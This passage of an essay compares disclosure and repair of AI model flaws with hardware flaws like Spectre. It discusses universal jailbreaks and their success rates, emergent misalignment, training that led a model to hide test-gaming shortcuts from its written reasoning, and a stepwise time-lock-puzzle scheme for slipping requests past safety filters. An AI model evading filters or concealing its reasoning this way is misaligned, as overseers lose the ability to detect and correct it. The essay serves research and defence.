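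An NDA without an end date also stops someone who finds a flaw from warning other developers. This matters because one prompt often works on several companies' models, as one Spectre attack can work on several companies' chips. It is unclear whether the two bounty programmes allow someone who reports such a prompt to Anthropic to then tell Google. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has said she could not see why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it.

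Google says its policy exists because jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and so do not suit a programme built for quick fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, its feedback button has no place to describe a method. Developers may also fear lawsuits, since a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

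### One jailbreak and several developers

Barton-Cooper had tried these channels. In September 2025, while building a tool for safety research, Barton-Cooper noticed that part of it could be turned into a universal jailbreak. The conversion took two or three hours for the first model. Within about three days, the jailbreak worked on three of the four leading models tried, without adjustments for each model.

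Later tests tried 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks on 23 models from seven companies. The jailbreak got full answers to at least 84 per cent of the requests on the nine most vulnerable models. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 never clearly complied, and it blocked every request when set to reason before answering. Kimi K3 resisted every request only in that setting. The tests did not include OpenAI's models.

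Reporting the jailbreak took far longer than finding it. Barton-Cooper used official channels where they existed and personal contacts elsewhere. In October 2025, the report to SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, got only an automatic reply. SpaceXAI's newer models later resisted the jailbreak much better, but the company never confirmed any connection to the report. Some developers fixed the problem, while others kept releasing models that had it.

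Michael Fire and Lior Rokach had similar trouble when they warned several developers about a different universal jailbreak. Futurism reports that some developers never replied and others said it was outside the scope of their bounty programmes.

Barton-Cooper eventually published the test results without the prompt, and offered the full details to affected developers and government institutes. This seems a sensible compromise. Customers could see which models were weak, and attackers learned little new because all the techniques were already in published papers. But Barton-Cooper had to make that judgement alone, with no neutral body to consult.

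### CERT/CC's notes on models

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) could be that body, and it has handled a few such cases. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published in January, covers a single model. Three months later it handled two jailbreaks that worked on most of the big chatbots with almost identical wording.

That second case shows how little a coordinator can do if companies do not take part. According to its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17. The note credits various companies with providing statements and changing their services, but its list of responses includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek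 called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the architecture. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although the note also names it among the affected services.

An older CERT/CC note had no embargo at all. In March 2020 Householder, Spring and colleagues warned about neural networks that sort things into categories, such as faces or road signs, and that learned by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. Let *f* be the trained network and *x* an input that it labels correctly as *y*. An attacker can look for a second input *x′* such that

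*|x − x′| < ε, but f(x′) = y′*

where *ε* is a very small number and *y′* is a wrong label of the attacker's choice. A person would see no difference between the two inputs. In one demonstration, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes.

The note describes a flaw in the training method rather than in any company's product, so CERT/CC notified nobody. CERT/CC also knew of no practical solution. Training on hostile examples makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee protection. Academics had published such attacks for years, so there was nothing left to keep secret, and a public warning was the only useful step.

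In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a first step towards a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and might gain from such a system, but the evidence about missing channels does not depend on that. Developers can ignore FLARE-AI, which is the same weakness the 2025 note showed.

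### Should a flaw in a model get a CVE number?

Coordinators need a way to refer to a flaw, and since 1999 the security field has used CVE numbers, public identifiers that the non-profit MITRE and its partners assign. Security teams search their systems for products with known CVE numbers and patch those. The dispute over whether a flaw in a model should get a number is therefore partly about whether anyone will be obliged to deal with it.

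In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the chip maker Nvidia argues that AI models generally should not get CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known security flaws. It compares a model to a database. When an attacker steals data by SQL injection, the database has worked as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed on the attacker's text. Similarly, Nvidia argues, a model that answers a jailbreak has only calculated an output from its weights, and the application around it should have caught the request. Nvidia adds that nearly every model is open to the same kinds of attack, so security teams could not act on a separate CVE for each one. It makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

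Most of those who decide what gets a CVE number seem to agree. OpenAI (2025) leaves jailbreaks out of its policy for assigning the numbers. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the system, a working group thought that most issues arise in applications and not in the models themselves. But the group's draft guidance does cover prompt injection.

The other side has a precedent in MD5, an old method of computing hashes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers, and points out that MD5 has one because attackers can make two files with the same hash. The flaw is in the mathematics, so every program that uses MD5 inherits it. The CVE rules of the time allowed one shared number for a design that nobody could use securely, which also made it clear that the designer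 had to fix the design.

Their practical argument is that organisations give more attention to flaws that have been assigned a number. US civilian agencies, for example, must patch known vulnerabilities, and officials usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE number. Machine-learning researchers had known about attacks on classifiers for years, but the people who ran the systems had no regular way to hear of them.

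Spectre weakens Nvidia's argument, because it too was a design flaw that nearly every fast processor shared, yet it got two CVE numbers. Meltdown got a third, and the numbers helped customers track which defences they had installed. Nvidia's argument is stronger for hosted models, because customers have nothing to install. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to bugs of any kind on its own servers.

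CVE numbers make the most sense for open-weight models. A hospital that runs a downloaded model has to find out about serious weaknesses for itself, and a CVE number would add a weakness to the scanning tools the hospital already uses. Giving every jailbreak its own number would still be useless, because there are too many. But if a better version of the model has removed a weakness, the hospital would at least learn from the number that it should switch.

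### The cryptography embargo of December 2026

AI companies now also have to manage secrets about flaws that their models find in other people's systems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods, and the only fix is to switch to different methods. The companies told the US government first. They have not named the affected methods, explained how the attacks work or given exact dates for the discoveries.

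They were partly trying to calm people down. Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about encryption now in use, and that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. Some people also confused these findings with separate research on encryption that Anthropic had published that Monday.

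The day before the joint statement, Soghoian (2026) criticised the secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew the details had promised to stay silent, and would lose access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. That left the public to interpret small clues, and the NSA may have provided one. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The government had not approved those methods anyway, so listing them proves little, but outsiders will read the list as closely as they read the Linux patches in 2017.

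Withholding the details does less harm here than it did with Meltdown. The replacement encryption method is already public, and a bank can start installing it without knowing what is wrong with the old method. Without the details, though, the bank cannot tell which systems to change first. Switching also does not protect encrypted data that someone has already copied.

It is uncertain how long the secret will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and others are building similar models. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping people develop such attacks, which suggests they expect others to try. They plan to move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, but many of their customers will probably take longer.

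### What an embargo achieves when rediscovery is easy

An embargo protects people only until somebody hostile finds the flaw too. If rediscoveries happen at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance of at least one during an embargo of *t* days is

*1 − e^(−t/m)*

The averages in this table are invented, but the last column is the length of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo:

| Average time between rediscoveries | 3 days | 90 days | 216 days |
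|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2% | 5% | 11% |
| 6 months | 2% | 39% | 69% |
| 2 weeks | 19% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Meltdown was probably closer to the second row than the first, since two more teams found it within seven months, perhaps with help from Fogh's post and the public patches. Those teams were experts in a small field, and all of them reported it. Someone looking for a jailbreak needs only an account and patience. Britain's AI Security Institute has repeatedly found universal jailbreaks within hours, and Barton-Cooper found one almost by accident. For many models the third row is probably the most realistic, though not everyone who looks for jailbreaks is a criminal, and two people may find different prompts with the same effect.

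This is a reason to keep embargoes on hosted models short, which is feasible because a provider doesn't have to wait for a computer maker to build a BIOS or for a customer to install it. Anthropic trained and deployed its new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A deadline of a few weeks would give most providers enough time to block a reported technique, though it would need to be slightly longer if several companies had to act together. After that, an indefinite NDA doesn't make the public safer unless the exact prompt would still work on another provider's model.

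Keeping the prompt private for longer can still help, because many people who would paste in a finished jailbreak would never spend days developing one, and the prompt may be easy to adapt after a fix. There is less reason to withhold the existence of the flaw, the models it affects and the time each developer took to respond. An attacker learns little from these facts, while customers and governments need them to choose between models.

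For an open-weight model, an embargo can give hosting companies time to prepare filters and the developer time to improve its next release. But it can't fix the copies people already have, and keeping a jailbreak prompt secret protects little when fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

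## Where the comparison with chips fails

When a chip maker learns of a flaw, its engineers can usually reproduce it, find the circuit responsible and test a repair against the chip's documented behavior. Getting the repair to customers takes longer. The developer of a hosted model can give everyone a new version within days, but may not know what to change or whether the change has worked.

### Replacing a model for everyone

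On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with them far too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and announced on 2 May that users had it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything. By contrast, when Intel withdrew its faulty microcode in January 2018, it could only ask computer makers, cloud companies and owners to stop using it.

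The faulty version of GPT-4o had spread just as easily. OpenAI says its automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A bad microcode update reaches customers more gradually, so the first people to have trouble can warn the rest.

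Going back also requires a version without the flaw. OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o since its launch (Willison, 2025), so it had recent versions to choose from. Going back doesn't fix jailbreaks or prompt injection, because earlier versions are vulnerable too, usually more so. Intel had the same problem with Spectre. A developer can also replace only the copies it controls, not open weights that people have already downloaded.

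### No complete statement of correct behaviour

Intel can publish errata sheets because it can compare its chips with a specification, which includes details as small as the number of pulses a USB port should send. The testers who disliked the new GPT-4o had no such number for how much a model should agree with someone. The right amount depends on the person and the subject, and nobody has defined it for every conversation.

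No one designed the mechanism that produces the agreement, either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the training data and goals, and the internal workings emerge from training. By contrast, Intel's designers decided what each cell of the Pentium's division table should contain, even though they got some cells wrong.

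Developers do write partial specifications. The "constitution" behind Anthropic's classifiers, for example, lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, but someone still has to judge which kind a particular answer is. Two engineers with the same processor manual should agree on the correct result of a division, whereas Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the same Fable 5 jailbreak was serious.

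Spectre complicates this contrast because the vulnerable chips also met their written specifications. Researchers responded by writing the missing specification, called a hardware-software contract, which sets out what a chip is allowed to reveal. So a field that lacks a specification covering some kind of flaw can write one later. Researchers could do this for Spectre because a leak has a mathematical definition.

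Dongol's definition of a secure agent and CaMeL's rule about trusted addresses show that some of an AI agent's behavior can be defined as strictly as a chip's. Flattery and dangerous advice have no comparable definition. The lack of a specification is therefore a serious obstacle to correcting what a model writes, but a much smaller one to controlling what its tools do.

### Finding the cause

Ken Shirriff could point to the five cells that made the Pentium divide wrongly, but nobody can yet do the same for the weights that let a particular jailbreak through. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, hope to change that, and in late 2026 they disagreed about how close they were.

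Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models completely, by splitting the network into parts and describing how they interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

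Two leading teams have turned away from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms, which suggests that the goal has proved difficult. But Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. A team under that pressure might put off a long project that it still thought possible.

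In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that AI models may be easier to understand than they seemed. A neuron in a network combines many numbers into one, and it responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts. Their favourite example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

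Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata found that about 90 per cent of the signals had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak signals are treated and what counts as one job.

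Among the essay's critics, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata's figures and Hilton's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Each transistor in the Pentium had a simple job that engineers understood. The bug was in how the table's contents fitted the arithmetic, and nobody could have found it by studying transistors one at a time. Similarly, explaining a model's failure requires knowing how its neurons worked together on that occasion, not just what each one responds to.

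A language model has many parts to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study published in November by Cammarata and others at Goodfire, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters at any moment. A reply by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), tested this on 23 open models by switching off as many neurons as possible for each token without making the predictions much worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number that had to stay on rose about twentyfold.

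Finding a flaw's cause is easier with a clean copy for comparison. axi0mX found the checkm8 bug by comparing two versions of Apple's software. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron before that training helped reveal the hidden behaviour. The method suits flaws that a developer has recently introduced, like GPT-4o's sycophancy. It helps less with prompt injection, because no version of the model was ever free of it.

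### Repairs that spread or hide

A microcode update changes only a few instructions, but training a model to behave differently in one situation adjusts weights that the model also uses in every other situation.

The best-known demonstration is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who called the effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or dangerous, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

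The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but reworded the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone did not cause the change. The assistant's deception in the original examples seems to have mattered too. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its hostility also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

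The experiment shows how far the effects of a narrow change can spread, but not how often ordinary repairs have such effects, because no developer would repair a model by training it to deceive people. The GPT-4o update is a milder example from a real product. OpenAI wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive but gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions, and the resulting model could worsen someone's mental health.

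Hardware fixes have side effects too. In January 2018, Intel's microcode updates for Spectre caused some computers to restart unexpectedly. But when a microcode update fails to correct an erratum, the original test can still detect it, whereas training an AI model can leave a fault in place and stop the original test from detecting it.

Google saw this happen in a small training run that was not part of any product. Models in training sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can often catch this by reading the model's reasoning, because the model may describe there what it is about to do. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts applied to the written reasoning by mistake.

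Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts, in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts, in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in the run and didn't mention 112 of them. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, it later took 1,260 and didn't mention 459. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while the number of suspicious words fell by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly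 and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents may have made current models seem better behaved than they are. If Anthropic uses those models' reasoning to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit this false appearance. According to the post, the incidents do not represent Anthropic's safety work in general.

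Attempts to remove knowledge can go wrong in a similar way. Developers have tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget a dangerous subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of public models that had been through unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Quizzing the models on the subject would not have revealed this. So researchers can sometimes tell that a repair was superficial by looking inside a model, even though nobody can fully explain one.

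### Failures that have a rate

A flawed Pentium gets Tim Coe's division wrong every time. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt may get nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the model fails, and they can learn little from a handful of passed tests.

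Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 prompts. If each trial is independent and fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

*0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956*

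| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if none fail. If one fails, the developer needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim. Somebody also has to judge all the answers, and any failures the judge misses make the model look safer than it is.

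Even a proven limit of one failure per 10,000 prompts might be too high for a popular product. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent one prompt a week, that limit would have allowed up to 50,000 failures a week.

Checking a repair takes more tests for a model than for a chip. One division was enough to show that a replacement Pentium worked. If a jailbreak used to succeed once in 100 tries, a developer needs 299 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that it now succeeds less often, and that result covers only one wording of the prompt.

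These numbers are a poor guide to an attacker's chances of success, because they apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If one prompt in a billion made the model fail every time, a test with 29,956 randomly chosen prompts would have about a 0.003 per cent chance of including one. The developer could truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who found such a prompt would succeed at every attempt. Attackers search for these prompts and learn from each refusal, which is how adaptive attacks broke 12 defences that had nearly perfect scores on fixed lists of prompts.

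The Pentium had this problem too, because Coe's division failed every time even though errors were rare in Intel's random tests. Some attacks on chips, such as Interrupt Injection, also succeed only some of the time.

Engineers could work out the conditions for failure in those cases. Once they knew which cells of the Pentium's division table were empty, they could describe every divisor that could trigger an error. Nobody can derive a list of dangerous prompts from a model's weights. Developers have to search for them, as attackers do, and cannot tell how many they have missed.

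### What a filter cannot guarantee

Developers who can't be sure of a model's weights can put a filter in front of it, but for some models no perfect filter exists if it has to run much faster than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The answer is 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and a rule of arithmetic lets them replace 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. The answer is then 2⁴, or 16. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 is hundreds of digits long, and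 only the person who made it knows its two factors. Everyone else has to do all the squarings in order, so extra computers do not help.

An attacker could use the puzzle to get a forbidden request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker has a small language model write a harmless-looking prompt. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose its words, and the attacker supplies the digits from step 1 in their place. The prompt reads like anything else the small model writes.
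3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt. It could discover the request only by solving the puzzle, and it does not have time.
4. The large model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The last step of the proof relies on a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to do this decoding, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. They proved that there are models no fast filter can protect, but they did not show that Claude or GPT-5.5 is one of them. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal activity.

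Ball and colleagues argue that developers should worry anyway, because attackers have often turned contrived flaws into real ones. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a weakness that had once seemed theoretical. A crude version of the researchers' attack also needs no puzzle, only a request written in a code that a large model can read but a small classifier can't. Developers could respond with a larger classifier, but one as capable as the main model would cost about as much to run, and they would still need to check its judgement.

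A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but the proof assumes that the harm in an answer is extremely hard to detect. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

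The closest counterpart for chips to the theorems on filtering is Mcilroy and colleagues' argument that software alone can't fully protect existing processors from Spectre. Their argument had immediate consequences for Chrome because it concerned processors that people were already using. The filtering theorems concern specially constructed models, so they give developers a reason not to promise a perfect filter but don't show how well a particular filter will work.

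They also leave room for some defences that developers already use. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers reads the main model's internal activity, which the filters in the proof can't do. If a model had to decrypt a request before answering it, the decrypted request would presumably leave some trace in that activity. A program that checks whether an email is going to a trusted address only needs to recognise one easily defined kind of harm.
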